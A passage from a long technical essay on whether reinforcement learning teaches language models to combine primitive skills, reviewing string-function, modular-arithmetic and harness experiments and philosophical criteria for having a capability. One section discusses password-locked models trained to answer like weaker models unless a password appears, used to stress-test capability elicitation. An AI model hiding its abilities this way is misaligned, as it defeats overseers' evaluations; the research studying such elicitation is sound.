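Cheng and colleagues go further and say that the ability to combine recall and reading was "functionally absent" before reinforcement learning. They drew up to 512 answers per question. The model trained on mixed questions matched its reinforced version by 32 attempts, but the model trained on the skills separately was still clearly behind its reinforced version at 512. However, the model trained on separate skills answered between a quarter and a third of the questions correctly with a single attempt, so it could already combine recall and reading in many cases. The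 ability could be absent only on the questions it never answered correctly, and even 512 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 0.6%.

Another of their findings fits latency better. Training on 50 mixed questions significantly improved the model with separate skills, whether by reinforcement learning or by imitation. With less than a tenth of the mixed questions, it matched a model trained on all of them.

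The requirement that a model first master every primitive was also only partly met here. A model trained on recall questions alone answered 94% of new ones correctly when the sequence of relations was familiar, but under 4% when one of the relations was new. Mixed questions with a new relation may therefore have tested a primitive that the model lacked, and some of the gain on those questions could come from learning that primitive.

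### Memorised chains

A similar problem affects an experiment in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reused 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and added ten routing patterns. These patterns determine whether a step receives the previous result, an earlier one or several joined together. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions to chains of depth three, then trained with reinforcement learning. On new chains of depth four, its success rate was 4.8% after imitation alone, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single steps and 42.6% after the same number of rounds of it on chains of depth three.

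These are success rates for one attempt. An average of 4.8% corresponds to only 4.4 bits of selection, so the result is possible even if solutions were already within reach before training. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, many problems could have a much lower rate than the average, but showing that would take more attempts at each problem.

The model may also have been unreliable at applying single functions. Reinforcement learning on only depth-three chains improved its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points. After imitation, it could evidently use some functions inside familiar chains but not on their own. In a related run, the model solved 83% of the depth-three chains it had seen and 22% of those it hadn't. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98% and 55%. Kong and colleagues interpret this as breaking memorised chains into reusable pieces that work in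 new combinations. If so, part of the gain comes from better use of single functions rather than skill at composition.

What the model had memorised also affected how much it gained from reinforcement learning. It generalised best when the chains used in reinforcement learning did not overlap with those it had imitated, and worst when it had already imitated all of them. When the researchers left four functions out of the imitation stage but included them in reinforcement learning, success on unseen chains of depth three rose only from 15% to 36%.

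Their theory, like that of Barzilai and colleagues, implies that rewards strengthen a choice only if the model already makes it sometimes and succeeds more often when it does. For example, if a model makes a choice in 10% of its outputs, and succeeds 50% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't, that choice appears in about 36% of the successful outputs.

### Tasks with no successes at all

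Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim about reach. They developed ProRL, a method for running reinforcement learning much longer than usual, and report tasks on which the base model found no correct solution "regardless of the amount of sampling", while the trained model solved every problem. No experiment can show that a model would fail regardless of the amount of sampling, because every experiment stops at some number of attempts. When Wu and colleagues later tested a ProRL model with more attempts, it lost its lead over the base model on dice problems but kept it on Boxnet, a planning task. Even that lead doesn't show that the model learned to combine steps it already knew, because ProRL's tasks were not built from primitives that researchers had taught and tested.

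*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case. The researchers taught a small model to apply string functions singly and in pairs, then tried reinforcement learning on chains of five. The model produced no correct answers during the run, so it received no reward and learned nothing.

The same model could still solve most of these chains when a program gave it one function at a time and used each answer as the input to the next. It got the final string right for 77% of the chains, about the rate expected if each step were right 95% of the time. If the steps were independent, it should have had a similar success rate when given the whole chain at once, but it solved none. It had never seen a chain of more than two functions, so it may not have known how to continue past the second.

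Shin and colleagues then briefly trained the model to imitate these assembled solutions, including the wrong ones. After that, the model sometimes solved whole chains, and reinforcement learning steadily improved it. Even counting the tokens spent preparing the solutions, this approach used half as many tokens as the failed run.

Whether these chains were latent in the model depends on how much help you allow. The model produced every intermediate string itself, without a stronger model to teach it, but the researchers' program supplied the rule for combining the steps, which the model seemed to lack. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model had to learn that rule from rewards on pairs.

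Chains like these are an extreme case. Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Python programs that combine three functions, using the larger model Qwen3.5-2B. With reinforcement learning alone, the model eventually solved 54.3% of the test problems. When it first imitated assembled solutions, it reached 55.6% with half the tokens, so the solutions made training more efficient but were not necessary.

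Another experiment trained models to imitate assembled solutions, without any reinforcement learning. On a route-finding task, models that started with single rooms learned to cross up to 13 connected ones, but only if they already solved single rooms reliably. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on the larger layouts, while one that solved 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

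Other limits remained even when the primitives were sound. One task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The program split a string in two, called the model to find the longest run in each half and kept the longer. This rule misses runs that cross the middle. The string 0111111200 contains six 1s in a row, but its halves, 01111 and 11200, contain runs of four and two. After training on such solutions, the model almost always failed when the true longest run was at least three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

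On a more practical task, Qwen3.5-2B learned 119 individual text-processing commands and then trained on sequences of two, three or four of them. These training sequences left out 30 commands, which the model kept training on individually. On new sequences of two to six commands, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in the training sequences, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. The model had learned every command individually, but it combined commands much more reliably when it had trained on combining those particular ones.

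## Experiments in which models had every primitive and still did not learn to combine them

In a comparison run, Yuan and colleagues gave their string model reinforcement learning on single functions only, which raised its accuracy on those functions to about 90%. If the steps in a composition succeeded independently, the model should then have got about 81% of pairs right and about 53% of compositions at depth six. Its accuracy instead stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero at depths three to six.

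### Why the product was too high

Dependence between errors can't explain this difference, because if two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed at least 80% of the time, however their errors are related. The measured rate can fall below 80% only if the steps fail more often in a chain than alone.

The model may have failed partly because some inputs were unfamiliar. The strings in the first training stage had 3 to 10 characters, but a function that doubles or mirrors its input can pass a 20-character string to the next function. Mostly, though, the model seems not to have attempted the chain. At depth three, it made much the same mistakes as before this training, mostly ignoring the chain or misreading its structure.

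Much as Motwani and colleagues added a factor for using earlier results, one can add a factor c, the probability that the model sets up the chain correctly:

P(chain succeeds) = c × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For pairs in this run, c was at most 0.25/0.81, or about 0.31. Practice on single functions raised the p's but raised c only slightly, if at all. Tests of isolated steps can't measure c.

Seeing many examples of single tasks may even make a model less likely to combine them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, which tested 12 open models using only examples in their prompts, without any training. In one task, an asterisk before two words means to replace each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means to swap their order, so "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". More examples of the combined task improved accuracy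 on it, but more examples of the single tasks usually reduced it. The models often performed only one of the operations, and adding examples of one operation made them more likely to perform only that one. Most of these models date from 2023, so newer ones may be less affected, but fine-tuning on single functions may also have made Yuan and colleagues' model more likely to apply only one.

### Composition gaps on ordinary problems

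*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) linked pairs of GSM8K problems, which were not designed for training experiments, and found that models' accuracy on the pairs also fell short of the product of their accuracies on the two halves. In four model families, the cheaper version did about as well as the more expensive one on single problems but clearly worse on pairs.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) looked only at examples for which a model had solved every step separately. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters still failed on 20% to 100% of the compositions, depending on the task. The failure rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but there was no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Reasoning before answering reduced failures from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini, and from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for DeepSeek-R1.

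Such a gap appears even when the product rule holds. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, independently on every attempt, it will fail 19% of compositions whose steps it has just solved separately. Ordinary errors on single steps can therefore explain the figure for o4-mini, but probably not a failure rate of 72%.

*AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on everyday problems that combine one commonsense step with one arithmetic step. Models averaged 51% accuracy on the whole problems, a gap of 29% from their accuracy on the separate steps. In about three quarters of the failures, the model could do each step on its own. The gap was as large for reasoning models, including ones trained with reinforcement learning, as for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Non-expert humans solved the whole problems about as often as they solved both steps separately.

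Some apparent failures come from grading. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a composition gap in 33% to 48% of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model. Another language model reviewed these cases and attributed 22% to 29% of them to checker or format errors. Removing those cases left a gap in 24% to 37% of families. The researchers also took 18 families confirmed as real failures and gave a different 8-billion-parameter model an outline and the correct answer to every intermediate step. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts.

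Comparing pass@k on subproblems with pass@k on the whole problem can make a model seem to have trouble combining skills when it has none. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two independent subproblems, each of which a model solves half the time. With two attempts at each subproblem, it solves both with probability 0.75², or 56%. With two attempts at the whole problem, it succeeds only 44% of the time, because it has to solve both parts in the same attempt. With a 5% success rate on each subproblem and 64 attempts, the figures are 93% and 15%.

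A theoretical paper, *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024), offers one reason why the true rate might fall below the product. When both problems share a context, the text of one can make the model worse at the other. The combined problem can then need more samples than the product of the numbers needed for its parts, and under the paper's assumptions, the ratio between the two can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. This effect would be in addition to the exponential decline that the product rule already predicts.

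### Two operations on five-digit strings

Qu tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations that it already performs almost perfectly. The two operations act on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134 and G then gives 12134. Applying G and then F gives 82137. Each problem chains two to four operations and includes both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string, and only a completely correct solution earns a reward.

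Qu taught some versions of three small models only F and others both operations. Some versions in each group then received 100 or 300 worked examples of chains. All of them went through the same 150 rounds of GRPO. The table gives the share of correct attempts before and after reinforcement learning, with 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems. The figures after reinforcement learning are averages of three runs.

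| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, then 100 chains | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.3%, 17.2% | 0.1%, 23.4% | 0.5%, 39.9% |
| F and G | 0%, 0% | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6.4%, 45.2% | 54.8%, 97.9% | 4.6%, 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75.1%, 98.8% | 96.0%, 98.9% | 19.2%, 86.8% |

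The models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation with near-perfect accuracy, so by the product rule they should have solved nearly every chain. They solved none in 9,600 attempts. By the rule of three, their average success probability was probably below 0.03%.

After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still scored zero. Gemma improved because of its rare successes on the training problems, but it solved only 50.0% of the test problems within 64 attempts, hardly more than with one attempt. Either it had learned to solve about half of them reliably and the rest almost never, or the three runs had very different results.

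For Qwen3-1.7B, a single pass through 100 examples probably reduced the selection a chain needed from more than 11 bits to about 4. Reinforcement learning could then supply much of the rest. The same 100 examples had no measurable effect on models that had learned only F, so separate practice on G was useful even though it did not produce any compositions by itself.

Models taught F and then given 300 chains almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. A test of isolated primitives can therefore miss a skill learned only as part of a chain.

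### Qu's three regimes and the handoff curve

Qu uses two measurements to predict what reinforcement learning will do. One is how often the model finds complete solutions within the sampling budget. The other, primitive coverage, is the success rate on the least reliable step when the model receives the correct input and is told which operation to perform. They define three regimes:

- In the amplification regime, the model has the primitives and finds complete solutions often enough, so reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.
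- In the composition-limited regime, it has the primitives but rarely finds complete solutions. It may need worked compositions, a curriculum or rewards for intermediate steps.
- In the acquisition-limited regime, it lacks both, and further teaching has to supply or strengthen the primitives.

If a model solves whole problems but fails the tests of their primitives, Qu recommends checking the tests first. The model may be using another method, or the tests may be badly designed.

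All three models that knew F and G fell into the composition-limited regime on the test problems, but only Gemma learned to combine them. Success on the training problems, where rewards are available, was the measurement that mattered. Qu also accepts that the experiments do not yet show that primitive coverage improves predictions once the rate of complete solutions is known.

To locate the difficulty within a solution, Qu proposes a handoff curve. The tester supplies the first t steps of a correct solution and measures the probability H(t) that the model finishes it. The composition gap at that point is

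G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

where H(0) is the success probability without help. Qu defines the curve but reports no measurements of it.

Supplying steps removes chances to make mistakes in them, so a handoff curve can rise even when a model has no trouble combining steps. If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each of five independent steps right, the product rule predicts that H will rise from 0.24% with no steps supplied to 9% with three and 30% with four. The curve is more informative when every step is reliable. For Qu's models, the product rule predicts a nearly flat curve close to 100%, so the observed H(0) of about zero shows that errors in individual steps don't explain the failure. The rest of the curve could show where the failure occurs.

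### Whether reinforcement learning needs two-part examples

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar limit in a different task. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and used arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Each problem required either computing the result of several operations on a starting number or finding the starting number from the result. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve both kinds by imitating worked solutions with two to five steps.

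They then linked such problems, so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. One version of the model had also been trained by imitation on linked pairs of one-step problems, while the other had seen no linked problems. Both then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The version that had seen pairs improved substantially, and the other did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but "does not learn composition from scratch", and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

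Whether the model had to learn composition from scratch depends on what counts as a primitive. It could already carry out up to five operations in a row within one problem, but it had not practised passing the answer from one problem to another. If each arithmetic operation is a primitive, the model had learned to compose before reinforcement learning began.

Reinforcement learning did help a model complete longer chains of steps within a single problem. A model that had learned to work backward from the result found the starting number in 38.9% of problems with six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised this to 96.0%, but the same training on problems of a familiar length, two to five steps, lowered it to 25.6%.

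A shortage of rewards does not obviously explain the failure on linked problems. The answer is always one of 11 symbols, so eight random guesses will include the correct one 53% of the time. But rewards for lucky guesses do not favour the right method, as in the parity example of Barzilai and colleagues. The researchers' other results fit this explanation. A model taught only to work forward scored 10.7% when it had to find the starting number in long problems, and 11.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. It was probably receiving rewards throughout without learning to work backward. A model that had already learned both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

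### Skills practised separately

Qu and Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded complete compositions. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded two skills separately, then tested the model on problems that need both. They used *OMEGA*, a set of generated mathematics problems, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems in each setting. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, but in most settings accuracy on the combined problems rose by only a few percentage points or not at all.

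The combinations in OMEGA require more than applying skills in sequence. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The model has to realise that a method for whole numbers also applies to polynomials. Neither training task teaches this, so one could count it as a missing primitive. Some of the separate skills also remained weak. Accuracy on one kind of pattern-matching problem rose only from 6% to 22%, so one would not expect the model to do well on combinations that depend on that skill.

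In the two settings with the largest gains, combined accuracy rose by 7.5 and 15 points. Sun and colleagues then replaced one or both of the practised skills with related ones. Replacing one reduced the gain considerably, and replacing both often removed it or made the result worse. Some transfer therefore occurred, but it depended on the particular skills practised.

Kong and colleagues also found that functions practised separately did not generalise well to deeper chains. They first left a third of their string functions out of reinforcement learning. Adding back chains that contained these functions recovered much of the lost performance, but adding back the functions alone did not work as well on deeper chains.

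### Transfer from compositions to single steps

He, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of practice most directly, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used data structures, which are ways for programs to organise information. A single-step task requires one change, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task adds further changes, such as deleting the item at position 0 to get [2, 4, 3] and then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

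He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single or composed tasks, with lengths of 5 to 10, and tested it on lengths up to 30. Training on single insertions helped slightly with chains of insertions. When chains mixed insertions and deletions, training on single operations gave little or no improvement. Training on chains improved performance on chains, and on single operations it matched or nearly matched training on single operations alone. Models from the OLMo and Llama families showed the same asymmetry on mixed chains.

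The researchers explain it with an inequality. Let ε be the error rate on single-step practice tasks and T the number of steps in a chain. Then

P(chain fails) ≤ C × ε

where C measures how well the practice tasks cover the situations that arise during a correct chain. If they cover them in exactly the right proportions, C equals T, so a 1% error rate guarantees at most 10% failures over ten steps. If one situation is five times as common in chains as in practice, C is at least 50 and the guarantee weakens to 50% failures or worse. A model could also get every practice task right except one rare situation and still fail every chain that contains it.

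Errors don't accumulate this way in transfer from chains to single steps. If an error in the first step always ruins the result, a model that solves 90% of chains must get at least 90% of first steps right. This supports transfer only to the kinds of single steps that begin chains. Training on chains also doesn't supply skills that the chains never require. He and colleagues found only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills.

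The comparison favours composed practice in one respect. Both kinds of training lasted 30 steps, but each composed problem contained several operations, so the model practised more operations in total. The strongest asymmetry appeared in a task that splits a list into parts and merges results from them, where the models were already near-perfect on single steps. With almost every output correct, GRPO would have had little to learn from, which may also explain the asymmetry, so this run is weak evidence about the value of separate practice.

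He and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small test in which models translate requests into calls to software tools. This test is weaker evidence about chains than the experiments with data structures, because its composed requests need several calls in parallel, so no call has to use another's result.

### Explanations for the conflict with the positive results

The failures after separate practice are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' positive result, which came from practice on pairs. Yuan and colleagues explain OMEGA's results this way, noting that its training contained no explicit incentive to compose. Their single-function run is harder to reconcile with the Algebrarium experiment, in which practice on single operations improved many chains. Algebrarium's problems look like ordinary sums with unfamiliar symbols, so the models may already have known how to work through a long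 expression and needed only to carry out each step more reliably.

The real disagreement is between experiments that rewarded compositions:

| Experiment | Shortest chain in reinforcement learning | What earned the reward | Result without earlier composition examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Two functions | Correct final string | The model learned to combine functions |
| Qu | Two operations | Correct final string and all intermediate strings | One of three models learned to combine operations |
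| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Three linked problems | Correct final answer, one of 11 symbols | No improvement |

The first two results fit the explanation that a model needs some successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' base model already solved many pairs when given repeated attempts, and Qu attributes the failure of the two Qwen models to the lack of any complete solution during training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result suggests that the successes must also come from the right method often enough to reinforce it. However, they started with three linked problems and so left out pairs, which would have been the easiest to learn from. The most useful next test would be reinforcement learning on pairs, without earlier examples of them.

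Knowledge from pretraining may also explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues wrote their chains in Python notation, for example func_2(func_16(x)). The functions were new to the model, but it had probably seen many programs that apply one function to the result of another. Reinforcement learning on pairs may have taught it to do the same with the new functions. Differences in pretraining could also explain why Gemma found a few solutions and the Qwen models found none, but successes were so rare that the difference could be due to chance.

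Fine-tuning on single tasks can also hide an ability that a model already had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was trained on 2,048 worked solutions, 20 times each, and in the version without pairs every solution stopped after one problem. If this taught the model to stop early, two-part examples may have done more to restore an existing ability than to teach a new one. In Qu's experiment, only 100 examples had a large effect, which fits this explanation, but F and G are so simple that a model might learn to chain them from scratch just as quickly. One could test this by defining the operations in the prompt and asking the models to chain them before any fine-tuning.

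The training settings differed as well. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 outputs per problem at temperature 1.0, used 50,000 problems and set no KL penalty. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew 8 outputs at temperature 0.7, used 1,024 problems and applied a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. All four of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' choices give a model less opportunity to find and adopt an unusual solution. They also tried larger groups of outputs per problem, a stronger penalty and a higher learning rate, and found that their original settings were close to the best. However, they ran these checks only on single problems with six to nine steps, not on linked problems.

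## Criteria for having a capability, tested on hard cases

According to premise 3 of the argument for a new capability, a model cannot do a task if no feasible amount of sampling would find a solution. The rival argument assumes that a model already has a solution if it has all the parts and gives the whole a nonzero probability. We can't decide between these premises by measuring success rates, because they differ on which success rates count as having a capability.

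### Five criteria

Take a class of problems, such as all chains of five string functions, and draw a problem x from it at random. Let p(x) be the model's success probability on x under stated prompts and sampling settings. There are at least five ways to say when the model can solve problems of this class:

| Criterion | The model has the capability if |
|---|---|
| Possibility | p(x) is above zero |
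| Budget | k attempts include a success with probability at least 95%, which requires a p(x) of about 3/k or more |
| Reliability | the average of p(x) over the class is at least r |
| Elicitation | the average reaches r when the model gets a prompt, hint or scaffold that someone fixed before drawing x |
| Light training | the average reaches r after training on a few examples, none of which is x |

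The cases below use k = 1,000 and r = 0.5.

Fixing the model's help in advance prevents that help from containing the answer to a particular problem. "Check each step" is allowed, but "the answer is hHtTkK" is not, because it would be useless for the next problem. Fixed help could still supply the skill itself. For example, a scaffold (a program that runs around the model) could contain a chess engine, which would let any beginner win. A system without the skill must therefore still fail when given the same help. This control is also needed when the help is light training.

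The six test cases are:

- **Monkey:** It presses 27 keys, the letters and a space, at random. A particular sonnet of 600 characters comes out with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵⁹.
- **Novice:** A beginner at darts hits the bullseye by luck once in 200 throws.
- **Lock:** Someone who doesn't know the code tries to open a combination lock with 10,000 possible codes.
- **Password:** A language model solves hard problems only if its prompt contains a password. Otherwise it answers like a much weaker model, because someone trained it to.
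- **Chess:** A person who knows only the rules has a position with a forced win in 20 moves. There are 30 legal moves each turn, and only one keeps the win. Random legal moves would succeed about three times in 10³⁰.
- **Chain:** A language model applies string functions well one at a time, when a program passes each result to the next call, but never solves a whole chain by itself. This is the model of Shin and colleagues, which got 77% of five-function chains right with the program's help.

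For the password model, the tester doesn't have the password unless the criterion allows help.

| Case | Possibility | Budget | Reliability | Elicitation | Light training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Novice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lock | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Password | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends on the lock |
| Chess | Yes | No | No | No | No |
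| Chain | Yes | No success seen | No | Yes | Partly |

### Luck and search

The possibility criterion gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish a skilled system from a random one. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a language model writes, but they conclude that very few claims about its abilities are true.

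The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that succeeding at something does not always show an ability to do it. In his example, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. If ability were just a kind of possibility, the player would have been able to hit the bull, because whatever happens is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) discusses this example and distinguishes two senses of ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in a simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. How much control is disputed.

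The budget criterion rules out the monkey but counts the novice as capable, because the novice has a 99% chance of hitting at least one bullseye in 1,000 throws. That is correct if one bullseye during a long afternoon is enough, but not if a match depends on the next throw.

The lock case fails with a budget of 1,000 tries and passes with 10,000 if the person tries each code once. At five seconds per code, this takes at most 14 hours. It is reasonable for the verdict to depend on patience, since a thief with a free weekend can open such a lock. But the thief can only enter some code on request, not the right one. In a similar case from Kenny, a person who can't see the faces of a pack of cards can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request or a black one on request.

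Searching for a lock's code works only because the lock opens at the right one. Similarly, when a model succeeds once in 1,000 samples, a checker has to pick out the correct answer. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the 1,000 answers to trust. Success within a budget is therefore an ability of the model and the checker together, and a high pass@k is of little use on a problem whose answers nobody can check.

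### Reliability and hidden skills

Requiring reliable success classifies the monkey, the novice, the lock and the chess player correctly. Romy Jaster's "success view", summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a philosophical version of this criterion. On this view, a person has the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it, because one failure barely changes the proportion.

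In machine learning, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of test items with similar conditions. A single wrong answer isn't enough to diagnose a missing capability, because it might come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. Grouping similar items also prevents a high average on easy problems from hiding complete failure on another kind.

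The required success rate, r, depends on the task. Good professional baseball batters have the rare ability to hit a fastball, although they fail more often than they succeed, whereas a calculator that added correctly three times in ten would be broken.

The password model shows that reliability under ordinary conditions is too strict a criterion for having a capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues used such models to test elicitation methods in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (2024). The builders can use the password to confirm that the skill is present, then check whether a method finds it without the password. If the password is 16 random characters, no realistic number of guesses will find it. A tester who draws a billion outputs without the password may see only weak answers, but it would be strange to say that the model lacks a skill its builders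 can bring out with the password.

Philosophers describe such cases as masking. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though the packing would keep it from breaking if struck. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to a perfect filter that blocks every output of some harmful kind. The model retains the ability, although the model and filter together lack it. A password lock is inside the model's parameters, so nobody can simply remove it as they could a filter. But the locked model still has the ability on Harding and Sharadin's account, because they treat the prompt as a background condition and the model reliably succeeds with at least one prompt.

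A model can also meet the reliability criterion without having the capability. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly and would do so every time, but it isn't adding. Harding and Sharadin also cite the language model BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts such as looking for shared words, and its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. The same problem arises when a model gets a composition right but skips a function that happens to leave its input unchanged.

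### Separating attempts from successes

To exclude such coincidences, Harding and Sharadin adapt the old philosophical idea that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their account, a model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". An output counts as a try if it is best explained as directed at the task. They don't claim that models have intentions.

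They suggest testing whether the output changes when the problem changes and stays the same when the problem is only reworded. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that always outputs 57 fails because its answer doesn't change with the numbers. An output can pass the test and still be wrong, so failed attempts count as well.

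The test would show whether the model was attempting the whole chain when it answered "hToEk", which only alternates the case of "htoek". If replacing "remove the vowels" with another operation left the answer unchanged, the model was attempting a single operation and doing it correctly. With random sampling, outputs can differ even when the prompt doesn't, so a tester would have to compare how often each answer appears before and after the change.

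The same success probability can have different causes. Suppose two models each solve a five-step problem once in 410 attempts. One works through the whole chain every time but gets each step right with probability 0.3. The other does not attempt the chain in 409 outputs out of 410 and completes it without mistakes in the remaining one. Their pass@k curves are identical, but by Harding and Sharadin's account, only the second model has the capability. A prompt that reliably made the second model start the chain would make it succeed every time. The same prompt would not help the first model, because it already starts the chain on every attempt.

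The model in Wang and colleagues' example is of the first kind. Yuan and colleagues' base model was closer to the second kind, because most of its errors at depth three came from ignoring the chain or misreading its structure. "Latent" therefore fits Yuan and colleagues' compositions better than it fits the chain in Wang and colleagues' example, although both groups argue that training added something new.

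The account has difficulty with a model that never tries. Taken literally, "it succeeds whenever it tries" is true of such a model, because there are no failed attempts. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when few outputs count as attempts, but an objection from Keith Lehrer goes further. He imagined a person whose aversion to red sweets is so strong that they cannot choose one. They would take a red sweet if they chose to, yet they are unable to take one. A model that would complete a chain if it began one, but cannot begin, may be in the same position. One could reply that a simple prompt might overcome the model's problem, but then whether the model has the capability depends on the prompt as much as on the conditional.

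### Help from prompts and outside programs

Under the elicitation criterion, the password model has its skill. So does the chain model, because the program that passes on intermediate results works for every chain and contains no answers. The second conclusion is harder to accept, because passing each result to the next step is part of composition, and the program does that part. The model and the program can solve the chain together, but this doesn't show that the model can compose.

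In the chess case, a strong player who supplied the winning move each turn would contribute about 98 bits of selection over the 20 moves, all of it specific to the position. In the string task, the program contributes one short rule, which is to apply the next function to the last result. It doesn't have to choose the functions, because the prompt already names them in order. The string model therefore lacks much less than the chess player does, even though both can carry out every step and both fail without help.

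In less artificial tasks, the model may have to work out how to divide the problem. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied this in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using several harnesses, which are programs that control what a model sees and which tools it can use. Their main harness, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps a long input outside the model. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input, gives smaller tasks to new copies of itself and combines their answers. Each call is meant to look like a problem the model can already solve, even if the complete task is unfamiliar.

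They tested two Qwen models on eight benchmarks, most with very long inputs. These are the average scores:

| Condition | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| In the RLM harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| In the harness, after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| In the harness, after reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

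The harness raised the stronger model's average score by nearly 16 points without any change to the model's parameters. This is good evidence that testing a model by itself can miss much of what it can contribute to. But about half of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are spread over about 456 million tokens of documents. The model alone scored zero there, probably because it could read only a tiny part of them. On the other seven benchmarks, the average rose from 34.8 to 43.4. The overall average therefore mixes two different gains, one from being able to read the evidence and one from combining skills better.

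The same harness made the weaker model worse. Reinforcement learning on short tasks only brought it back to about the score it had without the harness. When a harness doesn't help, that doesn't show the model lacks the skill being tested, because using the harness also takes skill. Under the elicitation criterion, a model has a skill if any permitted help brings it out, but a tester can try only some of that help.

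In a further experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a hint failed even though it described the right method. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on thousands of worked examples of dividing up tasks to produce RLM-27B. They then took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were independent, it should have completed about 90% of the chains, or more because it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy after solving each one lowered this to 47.2%. Training on examples of that method raised it to 77.5%.

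The predicted 90% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose tasks on which the model had done well. Even so, the results with and without the training differ by far more than the sampling error. The same training lowered the success rate of the original Qwen3.8-27B from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved only 57.7% of the tasks separately, so a method for linking solutions had fewer correct ones to use.

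Harding and Sharadin would say that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. They regard a model's boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that the model include whatever stays the same in every evaluation. A prompt that testers vary is then a background condition, while a harness that always accompanies the model is part of it. This rule clarifies which system a score describes. It doesn't determine how much of the 46.1 points to credit to Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote the code that divided the tasks but could run it only inside the harness.

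### Help from training

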